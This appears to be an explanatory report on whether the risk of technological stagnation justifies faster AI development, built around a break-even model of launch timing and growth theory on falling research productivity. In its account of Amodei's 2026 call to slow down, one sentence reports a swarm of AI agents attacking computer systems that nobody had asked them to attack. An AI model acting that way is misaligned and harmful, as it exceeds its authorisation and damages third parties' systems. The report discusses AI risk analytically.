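# Does the risk of stagnation justify faster AI development? The quantities that decide the dispute

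## The dispute and the quantities it turns on

People disagree about when, and whether, to build artificial intelligence that can do most human intellectual work. Those who want it sooner argue that without it, technological progress may stall for centuries while people go on dying of diseases that better medicine could cure. Others want to build it later because it could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early version of the problem in his essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and investors and the heads of the largest AI companies have joined the debate since 2023. Much of the disagreement is about a few quantities, such as how likely stagnation is and how much safer AI would become with each extra year.

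### The case for speed

New technology depends on new ideas, and researchers find the easy ones first. Steady progress therefore requires more researchers each decade than the last. The world met this need for two centuries because populations grew and more countries trained scientists. But people have fewer children as their countries grow richer, and a shrinking population cannot supply a growing number of researchers indefinitely. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* points out that the philosopher William MacAskill based his warning about stagnation in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) on ideas getting harder to find and fertility falling.

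In this debate, stagnation means a long period in which technological progress and growth in output per person slow to near zero for reasons other than a global catastrophe. Neither a recession nor a slow decade counts. During stagnation, a doctor might give a girl the same diagnosis and the same pills that her great-great-grandmother got.

With advanced AI, progress would no longer depend on the number of people. Advanced AI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that drives science and the economy. It would be something like a remote worker that a firm could assign to any desk job, from drafting a contract to designing a drug trial, and copy a million times. Writers also use the terms transformative AI, AGI (artificial general intelligence) and superintelligence. Superintelligence is the most demanding term because it means AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual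 task.

If progress stopped, the world would still have nuclear weapons and the knowledge to engineer viruses. It would have to live with both for centuries, without the defences that further progress might have brought.

Another quantity is the number of people who would die during a delay. Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, estimates that a decade of delay would mean nearly a billion deaths from disease and ageing among people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved. The figure looks high, since roughly sixty million people die each year from all causes, but his argument would be almost as strong with six hundred million. This harm does not depend on stagnation. It starts in the first year of any delay, whereas a decline in the number of researchers happens over generations.

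### The case for waiting

If advanced AI arrives ten years late, everyone who lives to see it still benefits, as do all later generations, but if it arrives on time and destroys humanity, there is no recovery. That would be an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also count, as would a stagnation that never ended, which is one reason the likely length of a stagnation matters so much.

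But permanence justifies waiting only if waiting also makes the catastrophe less likely. Otherwise, delay just postpones the same risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that extra time has become useful only recently. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers had little to study. Current models give researchers plenty to study, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

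AI systems may soon do most of that alignment work, which seems to weaken the case for giving human researchers more time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* replies that the AI systems' research would also take time. It also argues that anyone who accepts that humanity survives some realistic scenarios only by restraining AI, but still rejects restraint, is in effect planning to die in those scenarios. An opponent can answer that restraint would fail, or that it would lead to too many deaths in the other scenarios. The argument has little force without an estimate of how likely it is that survival requires restraint.

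### State risk and transition risk

A state risk is a danger that people face for as long as they stay in some condition. A family living on a flood plain could be flooded in any year, so moving away sooner reduces its total risk. A transition risk is a danger that comes from passing from one condition to another. A patient who needs an operation faces this risk once. Having the operation a month sooner does not by itself make it safer, but waiting may make it much safer if the patient uses the month to find a better surgeon.

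Advocates of speed tend to focus on the continuing risks of the present world. War or an engineered plague could strike in any year, so if advanced AI would bring protection, each year without it is another year of exposure. Advocates of waiting see the arrival of advanced AI as a one-time risk.

People also disagree about how to count AI's own dangers. *AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! newsletter article about a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell, compares developing safe AI to climbing a ladder with ten dangerous rungs. In this analogy, someone who climbs the ladder in five years spends less time in danger than someone who takes twenty. The faster climb is therefore safer if the danger builds up by the year. If each year carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, a number invented for illustration, the total risk would be about 18% over twenty years and about 5%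 over five.

If each rung instead carries a 1% risk no matter how long the climber stands on it, the total risk is just under 10% at either speed, and the slow climber has more time to test the next rung before stepping on it. AI probably involves both kinds of risk. Misuse is a state risk because criminals can misuse a poorly guarded model for as long as it is in service, while handing control to a system that nobody can later switch off is a one-time risk.

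Aschenbrenner and Trammell make another argument for speed that does not depend on how long each step lasts. They argue that richer societies will pay more for safety, so growth that raises the danger at first may later reduce it. They conclude that progress and survival usually do not conflict, but their paper is about technology in general over the long run, and the conclusion may not apply to one unusually dangerous technology over the next few years.

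### Never, later, or a year or two either way

Arguments about stagnation often conflate three choices with very different stakes: never building advanced AI; delaying it, perhaps by decades, until certain conditions are met; and shifting its arrival by a year or two in either direction.

Stagnation is a strong objection to never building advanced AI. If humanity gave up the technology permanently, it might survive for a hundred thousand years at roughly present living standards, until an asteroid or a supervolcano wiped it out. For anyone who counts the people who might otherwise have lived, that loss is nearly as large as extinction. But stagnation doesn't justify building AI in 2031 instead of 2033. A two-year delay means losing two years of benefits, plus whatever chance there is that the delay becomes permanent or that some other disaster strikes first.

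If each year of delay had, to take a made-up figure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to permanent stagnation, ten years of delay would carry about 1% of the stagnation loss that comes with never building AI. That could still be a large loss, but advocates of faster development would have to defend the one-in-a-thousand figure, and the severity of permanent stagnation is not evidence for it.

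People make the same mistake in the other direction when they treat an argument for delaying AI as an argument for never building it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* proposes that people avoid building potentially catastrophic machines at least while it remains unclear how dangerous they are, which need not rule out building them later.

Standing still also carries risks. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the campaign against nuclear power, whose successes led to more coal use because demand for energy kept growing. Similarly, if AI progress halted, existing systems would continue to produce disinformation and displace workers. The essay concludes only that both courses carry risks. It leaves open whether to accelerate AI development, shut it down, or pursue what it calls differential technological development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of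 dangerous ones.

Differential development, which means speeding up safer kinds of AI and slowing down more dangerous ones, would resolve the dispute if it kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the risk. One reader suggested to Barnett that developers speed up biological tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and slow down large language models. Barnett replied that medicine needs far more than better medical software, because new treatments depend on whole industries to develop, make and deliver them. He thinks general-purpose AI agents would do the most to build those industries, and that the abilities that make them so useful also make them dangerous. If he is right, nobody can have most of the benefit without most of the risk.

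Another reader asked him what "accelerating" meant. Taken literally, the word implies that AI is moving too slowly and that somebody should speed it up, and the reader wanted to know how. The question is fair, because a person can oppose every proposed slowdown without wanting to speed AI up. Acceleration and delay only make sense relative to when advanced AI would otherwise arrive.

### Who holds which position

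The investor Marc Andreessen argued bluntly for speed in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, in a passage that Fortune (2023) quoted, and he called preventable deaths of this kind a form of murder. He also described today's medicine as in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). The quoted passages don't allow for the possibility that a delay could save more lives than it loses.

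Barnett would accept a year's delay if it cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but he would refuse a decade's delay that cut it by one point. The first delay reduces the risk by ten points per year and the second by a tenth of a point per year, so his threshold lies somewhere between two rates that differ by a factor of a hundred. He favours acceleration because he thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would barely change the odds. He and Amodei therefore differ over facts at least as much as over principles. If the danger is large and a year or two would greatly reduce it, a short delay could meet Barnett's own threshold.

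Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to ban superintelligence, which they argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) would lead to human extinction if built with anything like current methods. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to stop anyone from building it. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has also drafted an international agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary*, its first article bars signatories from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. The draft also forbids training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, well below what today's leading models require. Yet the agreement's title refers to preventing the "premature" creation of superintelligence, so even this very strict proposal is formally a proposal for delay.

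In September 2026, Amodei asked for much less. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, so that safety work could keep up and outside evaluators could check it, and he said this did not mean halting training. He was worried about AI's growing role in building its own successors, and about an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, and in the same paragraph asked the industry to slow down. The two statements are consistent, because the first is about whether to continue development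 and the second is about how fast.

In 2022, MacAskill wrote "I just don't know" about whether it would be good to speed AI up, and he counted a lower risk of stagnation among the possible benefits. In a later comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says he still goes back and forth but leans towards thinking a speed-up mildly good for now. His reasons there concern safety. He expects an intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast progress once AI systems take over AI research, and thinks an earlier start would stretch it out because limits on computing power would hold it back more. He also thinks society would recognise the problem sooner. Once the explosion comes, he wants to slow it down.

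### The quantities

A break-even formula can combine most of these considerations into one figure, the level of AI risk at which another year of delay does as much good as harm. The list below gives the inputs and the direction of each one's effect.

- Transition risk (r) is the one-off probability that building advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe. A higher value favours waiting, provided that waiting lowers it.
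- The rate of safety progress (λ) is the proportion by which transition risk falls with each year of delay. A high rate favours waiting, though perhaps not for long, since most of the gain comes early.
- Background risk (b) is the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe from other causes while advanced AI does not exist. A higher value favours speed if advanced AI would reduce those dangers.
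- The stagnation rate (s) is the yearly probability of falling into stagnation during a delay. A higher value favours speed.
- The duration of stagnation (D) is the number of years it would last. A longer one favours speed.
- Each year of delay also costs people now alive some income and, above all, years of life. The larger that loss, the stronger the case for speed.
- Giving weight to possible future people makes extinction far worse and usually favours waiting, but it also makes endless stagnation worse.
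- Pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later, favours speed. It makes delay expensive and shrinks the distant future that extinction would destroy.
- If AI systems that replaced humanity would have lives of value themselves, an AI catastrophe would destroy less, and the case for waiting weakens.

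## When waiting pays: a break-even formula

Waiting to launch advanced AI gives safety work more time but leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. D. Binder modeled this trade-off in 2021, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites the model as a minimalist treatment of the timing problem. In the model, the only goal is to maximize the probability of surviving both the wait and the launch.

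### Binder's model

Suppose catastrophes unrelated to AI strike at a constant yearly rate b. Humanity then has a probability e<sup>−bt</sup> of surviving t years, where e is about 2.718. If b is 0.1% a year, humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving one year and about a 90% chance of surviving a century.

Launching AI today would carry a transition risk of r<sub>0</sub>. Binder assumes that each year of safety work removes the same proportion, λ, of whatever risk remains, so a launch after t years carries a risk of r = r<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−λt</sup>. The probability of surviving both the wait and the launch is

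W(t) = e<sup>−bt</sup> × (1 − r<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−λt</sup>).

It pays to keep waiting as long as W is still rising. Differentiating W and dividing by W gives its proportional growth rate, λr/(1−r) − b, so waiting pays while

λr/(1−r) > b.

One more year of safety work lowers the transition risk by λr. The same year brings a chance b of some other catastrophe, but that chance only matters if the launch would have succeeded, which has probability 1 − r. (A civilisation that AI was about to destroy loses little if a nuclear war gets there first.) Waiting therefore pays while λr is larger than b(1−r), and the two are equal at the break-even risk

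r* = b/(λ+b).

In Binder's example, transition risk falls by 10% a year and b is 0.1% a year, so r* is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. When the transition risk is 20%, waiting another year lowers it by about two percentage points and loses less than a tenth of a point. Once the risk has fallen to 1%, the gain and loss from another year are each a tenth of a point, so there is no reason left to wait. If b is 1% a year instead, r* rises to about 9%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

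The best delay is the time the risk takes to fall from r<sub>0</sub> to r*, which is ln(r<sub>0</sub>/r*)/λ years (ln is the natural logarithm). If r<sub>0</sub> is already below r*, the best delay is zero. If the risk starts at 20%, Binder's lower value of b gives a best delay of about 30 years, which raises the overall chance of survival from 80% to 96%. With b at 1%, the best delay is about 8 years and raises the chance of survival only to 84%.

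Faster safety progress can shorten the best delay. Bostrom finds that both very fast and very slow progress favour an early launch, and the formula gives the same pattern. With a starting risk of 20% and a b of 1%, safety improves too slowly to justify any delay if λ is below 4% a year. The best delay is about 8 years when λ is 10%, but under 5 years when λ is 50%, because most of the risk has been removed by then.

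The benefit of a delay can't exceed the risk it removes, so even if waiting made AI perfectly safe, a society facing a 20% transition risk should not wait until other catastrophes had a 20% chance of destroying it first. That limits the delay to 223 years if b is 0.1%, and 22 years if b is 1%. Binder also points out that if b never falls towards zero, launching eventually is better than never launching, however dangerous AI remains, because a constant yearly risk makes eventual extinction certain. This argument fails if people can find some other way to make the world steadily safer.

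These results also depend on the assumption that safety improves by a constant proportion. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) instead assumes that risk starts at 50% and falls by a constant amount, about one percentage point a year. On that assumption, there is no break-even level of risk. If the yearly risk from everything else is below 1%, waiting pays for the full 50 years it takes to solve the alignment problem. In Binder's model, the same first-year gain means a λ of 2%. With b at 0.1%, the best delay is about 118 years, and the launch still carries a risk of almost 5% because each year removes less risk than the year before.

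Comparing one year's gain with one year's loss can also mislead if the rates change over time. Waiting might not be worthwhile this year but have a large net benefit later, for instance if safety research speeds up once researchers can study more capable systems. Binder notes that the condition applies only locally for this reason.

### Actors who fear for their own survival

In Binder's model, b is the rate at which catastrophes destroy all of humanity. Many decision-makers care more about the survival of their own country, people or ideals, which can be destroyed even if humanity survives. They face a higher yearly risk of losing what they care about, so they will accept a more dangerous launch.

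If risk falls by 10% a year, a government that thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war has a break-even risk of 9%, even if humanity's is 1%. It would launch about 22 years earlier than is best for humanity. Individuals have even more reason to hurry. Bostrom derives a threshold of the same form with people's ordinary death rate, which he sets at 2.5% a year, in place of b. With risk falling at the same rate, that gives a break-even risk of up to about 20%.

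Binder concludes from this that sharing a safety technique could increase the danger. Suppose the technique cuts the transition risk from 12% to 7%. The government was waiting at 12% but launches at 7%, although humanity would be better off if it waited until the risk fell to 1%.

But the model doesn't quite support this conclusion. If the government had never received the technique, the risk would have fallen to 9% within three years anyway, and the government would have launched then, at a higher risk than 7%. Sharing the technique does harm only if something would have prevented that later launch, such as a treaty or the end of the crisis that frightened the government. That could well happen, but the conclusion depends on adding it as an assumption.

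### Adding stagnation

Binder's model does not include stagnation. This report adds the following term so that the formula can cover the case for speed.

Suppose that each year of delay brings a probability s that the world falls into a stagnation lasting D years, during which nobody builds advanced AI. The world stays exposed to the background risk b throughout, so the probability that a catastrophe strikes before the recovery is

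L = 1 − e<sup>−bD</sup>.

A year of delay then costs the direct risk b, plus the chance of stagnation multiplied by the chance that the stagnation ends in catastrophe:

h = b + sL.

The model is unchanged except that h replaces b. The break-even risk becomes r* = h/(λ+h), and the best delay is still ln(r<sub>0</sub>/r*)/λ, or zero if r<sub>0</sub> is below r*.

Suppose b is 0.1% and, purely for illustration, s is 1% and stagnation lasts 300 years (D). L is then about 26%, so stagnation adds 0.26 percentage points to the yearly loss from waiting, which rises from 0.1% to 0.36%. The break-even risk rises from 1% to 3.5%, and the best delay for a starting risk of 20% falls from 30 years to 18.

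When bD is small, L is roughly bD, and h is roughly b(1 + sD). The product sD is the average number of stagnant years that one year of delay brings, three in this example. Stagnation therefore multiplies the background danger, and if that danger is tiny, even a long stagnation barely changes the answer. L also cannot exceed 1, so stagnation can never add more than s to h, even if it lasts forever.

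The extension assumes that AI built after a recovery is as risky as AI built at the planned date. The later launch might be safer if a few researchers kept working on alignment through three centuries of stagnation, and h would then overstate the harm from stagnation. But if the laboratories closed and the treaties lapsed, the recovered world might have to relearn how to build AI safely, and h would understate that harm. The formula also uses the same b before and during stagnation, although a halt to new weapons and defences could raise or lower it.

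Like Binder's model, the extension counts only the chance of reaching a good future. It leaves out the deaths and lost income of the stagnant centuries, and that omission matters a lot to anyone who cares mainly about people now alive.

### If the delay never ends

A delay could also become permanent. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire includes a moratorium that governments present as a brief chance for safety work to catch up but then never lift. Let q be the probability that a delay, however short, becomes permanent. The model treats a permanent delay as a total loss because a constant background risk would eventually destroy humanity.

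A delay of t years is then worth having only if

(1 − q) × e<sup>−ht</sup> × (1 − r<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−λt</sup>) > 1 − r<sub>0</sub>.

Since q is the same however long the delay lasts, it doesn't affect r* or the best length of a delay. But a delay is worthwhile only if its total gain exceeds q. The table gives the results for a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. The last column shows the largest q at which the best delay is still better than launching at once.

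| b | s | D | h | r* | Best delay | Largest acceptable q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0 | – | 0.10% | 1.0% | 30 years | 17% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 300 years | 0.13% | 1.2% | 28 years | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 300 years | 0.36% | 3.5% | 18 years | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1% | endless | 1.10% | 9.9% | 7 years | 4% |
| 1% | 0 | – | 1.00% | 9.1% | 8 years | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 300 years | 1.95% | 16.3% | 2 years | 0.5% |

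Under the assumptions in the last row, a two-year delay raises the chance of survival by less than half a percentage point, so a 1-in-200 chance that the ban never ends is enough to cancel the gain. Under the assumptions in the first row, people could accept a 1-in-6 chance of a permanent ban.

A fixed q also weighs most against short delays. With the first row's inputs and a q of 3%, a one-year pause does more harm than good, because it raises the chance of survival by about two percentage points and risks slightly more than that. A 30-year pause with the same q is clearly worthwhile. So someone who thinks any interruption could become permanent has reason to choose a long delay or none at all.

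q probably depends on who does the pausing. Bostrom thinks the danger is small when a leading company uses its head start to pause, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. He considers the danger larger for a government moratorium, especially one that arises from a political movement against AI. He considers it larger still for a tightly enforced worldwide ban, because development could not continue anywhere.

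Bostrom also describes how a delay could go on indefinitely without anyone deciding to make it permanent. Each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may think "not today". They may be mostly healthy and not very old, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades, and their successors may be in the same position. Because the chance of this grows with each postponement, it would be better to include it in s, with an endless D, than in a fixed q. He thinks competition would probably prevent it unless a single dominant power or an international body controlled the timing.

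### Rivals, gradual deployment and tests

Binder's formula has a single decision-maker, but companies and countries compete to build advanced AI. A company may lose its lead by waiting, and it bears only part of the danger it creates by hurrying. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories during a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates the engineering behind machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months when the laboratories race. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

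Those figures are not forecasts, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the competition so that the model's laboratories race at the assumed speed. The model's more useful result is that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches a similarly bleak conclusion with a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms makes development faster and more dangerous, and once there are enough firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

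Rivals also limit how long a delay can last. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats a country's lead as a deadline and uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If the formula gives a best delay of 18 years but the leader is only one year ahead, it can wait the other 17 without losing its lead only if the rival stops too.

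Binder also treats the launch as a single event, but companies release a series of systems and keep each one in use while they build the next. Bostrom acknowledges this and expects the basic trade-off to carry over to a gradual process, but it may not. A pause stops the transition risk of moving to more capable systems, but the state risk from systems already in use continues. In Gan's model, slowing down only adds to the risk if all the danger comes at a constant rate from systems in use and safety knowledge grows at the same pace however fast laboratories develop AI.

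Other new technologies complicate the background risk in a similar way. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that the strongest reason to hurry is the danger from inventions such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology, which would raise the risk suddenly when they arrived. A constant b cannot represent such a jump. Delaying AI adds more risk if it means facing those inventions without AI's help, and less if whatever delays AI also delays them.

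The formula includes only two outcomes, success and ruin. A rushed launch that left most people alive but badly off would need a value between 0 and 1. Binder ignores futures full of suffering and the differences between good futures. If extra time also made good outcomes better, for example by giving societies time to decide who should control the technology, waiting would be worth more than the formula implies.

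Finally, the formula takes r<sub>0</sub> and λ as known. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so a regulator has to write the rules without knowing λ. Bostrom models a decision-maker who doesn't know the initial risk either, and thinks it equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, the decision-maker runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best launch date then depends on the results, coming earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. When an informative test is due soon, it can make sense to wait for the result even if the estimated risk is already below r*, because a failure could change the decision.

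## How likely stagnation is without advanced AI

The break-even formula requires a value for s, the yearly chance of stagnation during a delay. This value can't be estimated from past data, because growth in the most advanced economies has been roughly steady since 1800. People who worry about stagnation rely on an economic theory about where new ideas come from and on forecasts of how many people will be alive to have them. In 2022, two writers published probabilities of stagnation this century that differ by a factor of seven.

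### Why growth depends on the number of researchers

Everyone can use the same idea at the same time. If a chemist finds a cheaper way to make fertiliser, every farmer in the world can benefit, whereas a tractor can plough only one field at a time. A larger population has more chemists and finds more ideas, so each person ends up richer.

Very small populations may even lose ideas. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia about 12,000 years ago. The islanders gradually stopped making complex tools, and their last bone tools date from about 3,500 years ago, as MacAskill recounts in the end notes to *What We Owe The Future*.

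Ideas are also getting harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips on the schedule known as Moore's Law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity, the growth that a given amount of research produces, has fallen by a factor of 41 across the US economy since the 1930s.

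MacAskill extends the estimate back to 1800 and finds a fall of at least 500-fold. He estimates that the population able to contribute to frontier research grew about 15-fold and the share of people doing research about 30-fold, while the growth rate hardly changed. The figure is rough, but it would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to reverse the conclusion.

Economists express the relationship in what they call a semi-endogenous growth model. In the version in Jones (2022), *The End of Economic Growth?*, technology grows each year at the rate

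g = αN<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>.

N is the number of researchers and A is the current level of technology. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, and less than 1 if they partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and α is a constant. For simplicity, Jones treats everyone as a possible source of ideas.

If λ is 1, evidence from Bloom and colleagues suggests that β is about 3. Doubling the level of technology then makes each researcher one-eighth as productive, so steady growth requires eight times as many researchers for each doubling. Growth of 1% a year requires the number of researchers to grow by 3% a year. MacAskill uses a fourfold increase per doubling instead, because the eightfold figure relies on a measure of technology that leaves out the extra machines and buildings that better technology makes worthwhile.

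The table applies the formula to a world that starts with 1% growth, with λ = 1 and β = 3, and assumes that income per person rises in step with technology. Each cell gives the growth rate followed by income per person, with today's income set at 100.

| Years from now | Research force grows 3% a year | Research force stays constant | Research force shrinks 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.00%; 111 | 0.77%; 109 | 0.70%; 109 |
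| 50 | 1.00%; 165 | 0.40%; 136 | 0.28%; 130 |
| 100 | 1.00%; 272 | 0.25%; 159 | 0.13%; 143 |
| 200 | 1.00%; 739 | 0.14%; 191 | 0.04%; 153 |

If the number of researchers stays constant, growth slows because new ideas get harder to find. It takes 300 years to fall to 0.1%, but income keeps rising without limit.

A research force that shrinks by 1% a year will only ever do as much work as today's researchers would do in 100 years. It can therefore find only a limited number of ideas, and income levels off about 59% above today's. Jones gets a range of 60% to 90% from two sets of estimates. His formula implies that technology would cover half the distance to its ceiling in about 50 to 75 years. (The 85 to 133 years printed in his paper fit a population that shrinks by half a per cent a year.)

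Population decline would end growth even if ideas were not getting harder to find. If β were zero, a constant research force would produce steady growth forever, but if the research force shrank by 1% a year, income would level off at about 2.7 times today's level. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards stall while the population slowly vanishes. He describes it as a possibility that deserves attention, not a forecast.

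### Will the research force shrink?

A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to hold steady. In the 2019 UN figures Jones uses, the fertility rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Since then, China's rate may have fallen to 1.3 and India's has dropped to about 2.0, according to What We Owe The Future.

World population is still growing, however, and forecasters disagree about when it will peak. In 2019 the UN expected growth to slow but continue until 2100. A year later, the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation projected a peak soon after mid-century and a substantial fall by 2100. MacAskill found that projection more convincing. By 2024 the UN also expected a peak, at about 10.3 billion people in the 2080s.

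The populations of the countries that do most of the research will shrink sooner than the world's population as a whole. Deaths already exceed births in Japan, Germany, Italy and Spain. The economist Robin Hanson expects innovation to nearly stop once a falling population makes the world economy shrink, and to resume only when insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, have become numerous.

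But the number of researchers can grow for a long time after the population stops growing. The United States spent about 3% of its output on research and development in 2019. If the world's research effort per person could rise tenfold, total effort could grow by 3% a year for 77 years with a constant population, or for 58 years with a population shrinking by 1% a year. Such an expansion would be extremely expensive, and the later recruits might be less talented than the first.

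Many people have also had little opportunity to contribute to frontier research. MacAskill roughly estimates that 3.6 billion people, less than half of humanity, have that opportunity. Including everyone else would supply about 25 years of the necessary growth. So the theory gives good reason to expect slower growth eventually, but much weaker reason to expect growth to stop before 2100.

Governments could also try to raise birth rates. In a fuller version of Jones's model, where families choose how many children to have, policies such as child subsidies can restore permanent growth if they start early enough. Once technological growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy can't prevent the Empty Planet. In the simple model, if the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, technological growth takes about 165 years to fall from 1% to 0.1%.

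### The 35% and 5% estimates

MacAskill gives a 35% chance that growth this century slows and tends towards stagnation, 30% that it accelerates, 25% that it continues at 2–4% a year, and 10% that a catastrophe kills billions. He warned that he would probably disagree with several of these numbers by the time the book came out.

Eli Lifland (2022), in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, puts the chance of stagnation at 5%. Five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, gave estimates ranging from 1% to 10%, which also combined to 5%. Lifland was one of the five, so the group's figure isn't independent of his.

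Most of the gap comes from their views about AI. Lifland thought there was an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100, which leaves at most 20% for stagnation. MacAskill's notes give no direct figure for AI, so Lifland infers one of about 33% by adding MacAskill's 3% for an AI takeover to his 30% for accelerating growth. Each man's probability of stagnation in a world without transformative AI is then

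- MacAskill: 35/67, or about 52%;
- Lifland: 5/20, or 25%.

Lifland's and MacAskill's estimates of the probability of stagnation differ sevenfold overall, but only twofold for worlds without AI. Lifland is 95% confident that MacAskill's overall estimate of 35% is too high, but only 75% confident that MacAskill's estimate for worlds without AI is too high.

Both new figures are sensitive to the estimates behind them. Lifland thought further reflection might move his 80% for AI to anywhere between 60% and 90%. If his 5% for stagnation stayed the same, the 25% would fall to 12.5% with AI at 60% and rise to 50% with AI at 90%. A forecaster who gave stagnation 10%, the top of the Samotsvety range, and shared the group's 81% for transformative AI would get 53%, slightly above MacAskill's figure. MacAskill's figure rises to 58% if it excludes worlds in which a catastrophe strikes.

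MacAskill's category also covers more than near-zero growth per person, because his four possibilities concern the growth of total world output. If the population shrank by 1% a year while income per person grew by 1%, total output would stand still, but people would still get richer. And even if the research force began shrinking by 1% a year today, the formula behind the table gives growth in income per person of about 0.2% in 2100. A severe slowdown could easily count towards his 35% without being a complete halt, so 52% is probably too high for a complete halt this century.

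Both estimates predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. MacAskill now expects an intelligence explosion, so he presumably no longer thinks stagnation is the most likely course for the century. His overall estimate of 35% is therefore out of date, but the 52% might not have changed much, because it already assumes that advanced AI does not arrive.

### AI that fails and AI that waits

Someone considering a 50-year delay needs to know how likely stagnation would be during those 50 years. The 35% and 5% figures don't measure this, because they include worlds where AI arrives and prevents stagnation. The 52% and 25% figures come closer, but they cover worlds where AI is absent for any reason, not only because of a delay.

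In 2022, one obvious reason AI might not arrive by 2100 was that it could prove too hard to build. If so, ideas in other fields might also be harder to find than people expected, making stagnation more likely with or without AI. The chance of stagnation in cases where AI never arrives may therefore overstate the risk of delaying it. Similarly, a hospital would overstate the danger of postponing an operation if it looked at patients who never had it, since many of them were too ill for surgery.

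A world that could build AI but chooses to wait has better prospects than one where some obstacle prevented AI, because its researchers have not run into that obstacle. Its governments can also allow AI after all if growth begins to fail, unless the delay has become impossible to end.

But a ban could also make stagnation more likely. Restrictions on chips and computing would slow every field that depends on them, and a society willing to enforce a ban for decades might turn against new technology in general. Overall, the 25% and 52% figures probably overstate the danger of a delay that stays narrow and reversible, but they could understate the danger of a broad and permanent ban.

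### Other technologies and mismeasured progress

Lifland thinks that human cloning and genetic enhancement are already feasible or nearly so, and that taboos are the main obstacle. He expects that at least some countries would try them if stagnation looked likely, because a country that succeeded could become a world power. Mu-Ming Poo, one of the scientists who reported cloning macaque monkeys, said in 2018 that there was no technical barrier to cloning humans.

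In the growth formula, a generation of more gifted scientists has the same effect as a larger research force. Suppose growth had faded to 0.25% and a programme to produce such a generation doubled the effective research force once. Growth would rise to 0.5% and take about 67 years to fade back to 0.25%. The children would need about 25 years to grow up, but growth fades slowly enough to leave time for that.

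Lifland is right that a single country could delay stagnation for everyone by using genetic enhancement, since its ideas would spread. It is much less certain that any country would do so on the necessary scale. Doubling the world's research force would take millions of genetically enhanced children, and he doesn't estimate how much the enhancement would improve their research. Continued growth would also require further improvements in each generation.

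His other main argument is that official statistics miss much of recent progress. People get search engines and other online services free, so these add little to measured output, although many people would give up a lot of income to keep them. Lifland also thinks that new research can take a long time to affect output. He accepts that research effort has grown 500-fold since 1800, but suggests that the true rate of progress may have risen 5- to 50-fold.

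Even then, research productivity would have fallen 10- to 100-fold, so ideas would still be getting harder to find. The suggested range is also hard to believe as a description of living standards. Productivity in England grew by about 1.7% a year in the early and middle nineteenth century. Five times that rate would be more than 8% a year, enough to double living standards in under nine years. Lifland could reply that much of the progress has yet to reach people's lives, but that part of his case is a prediction.

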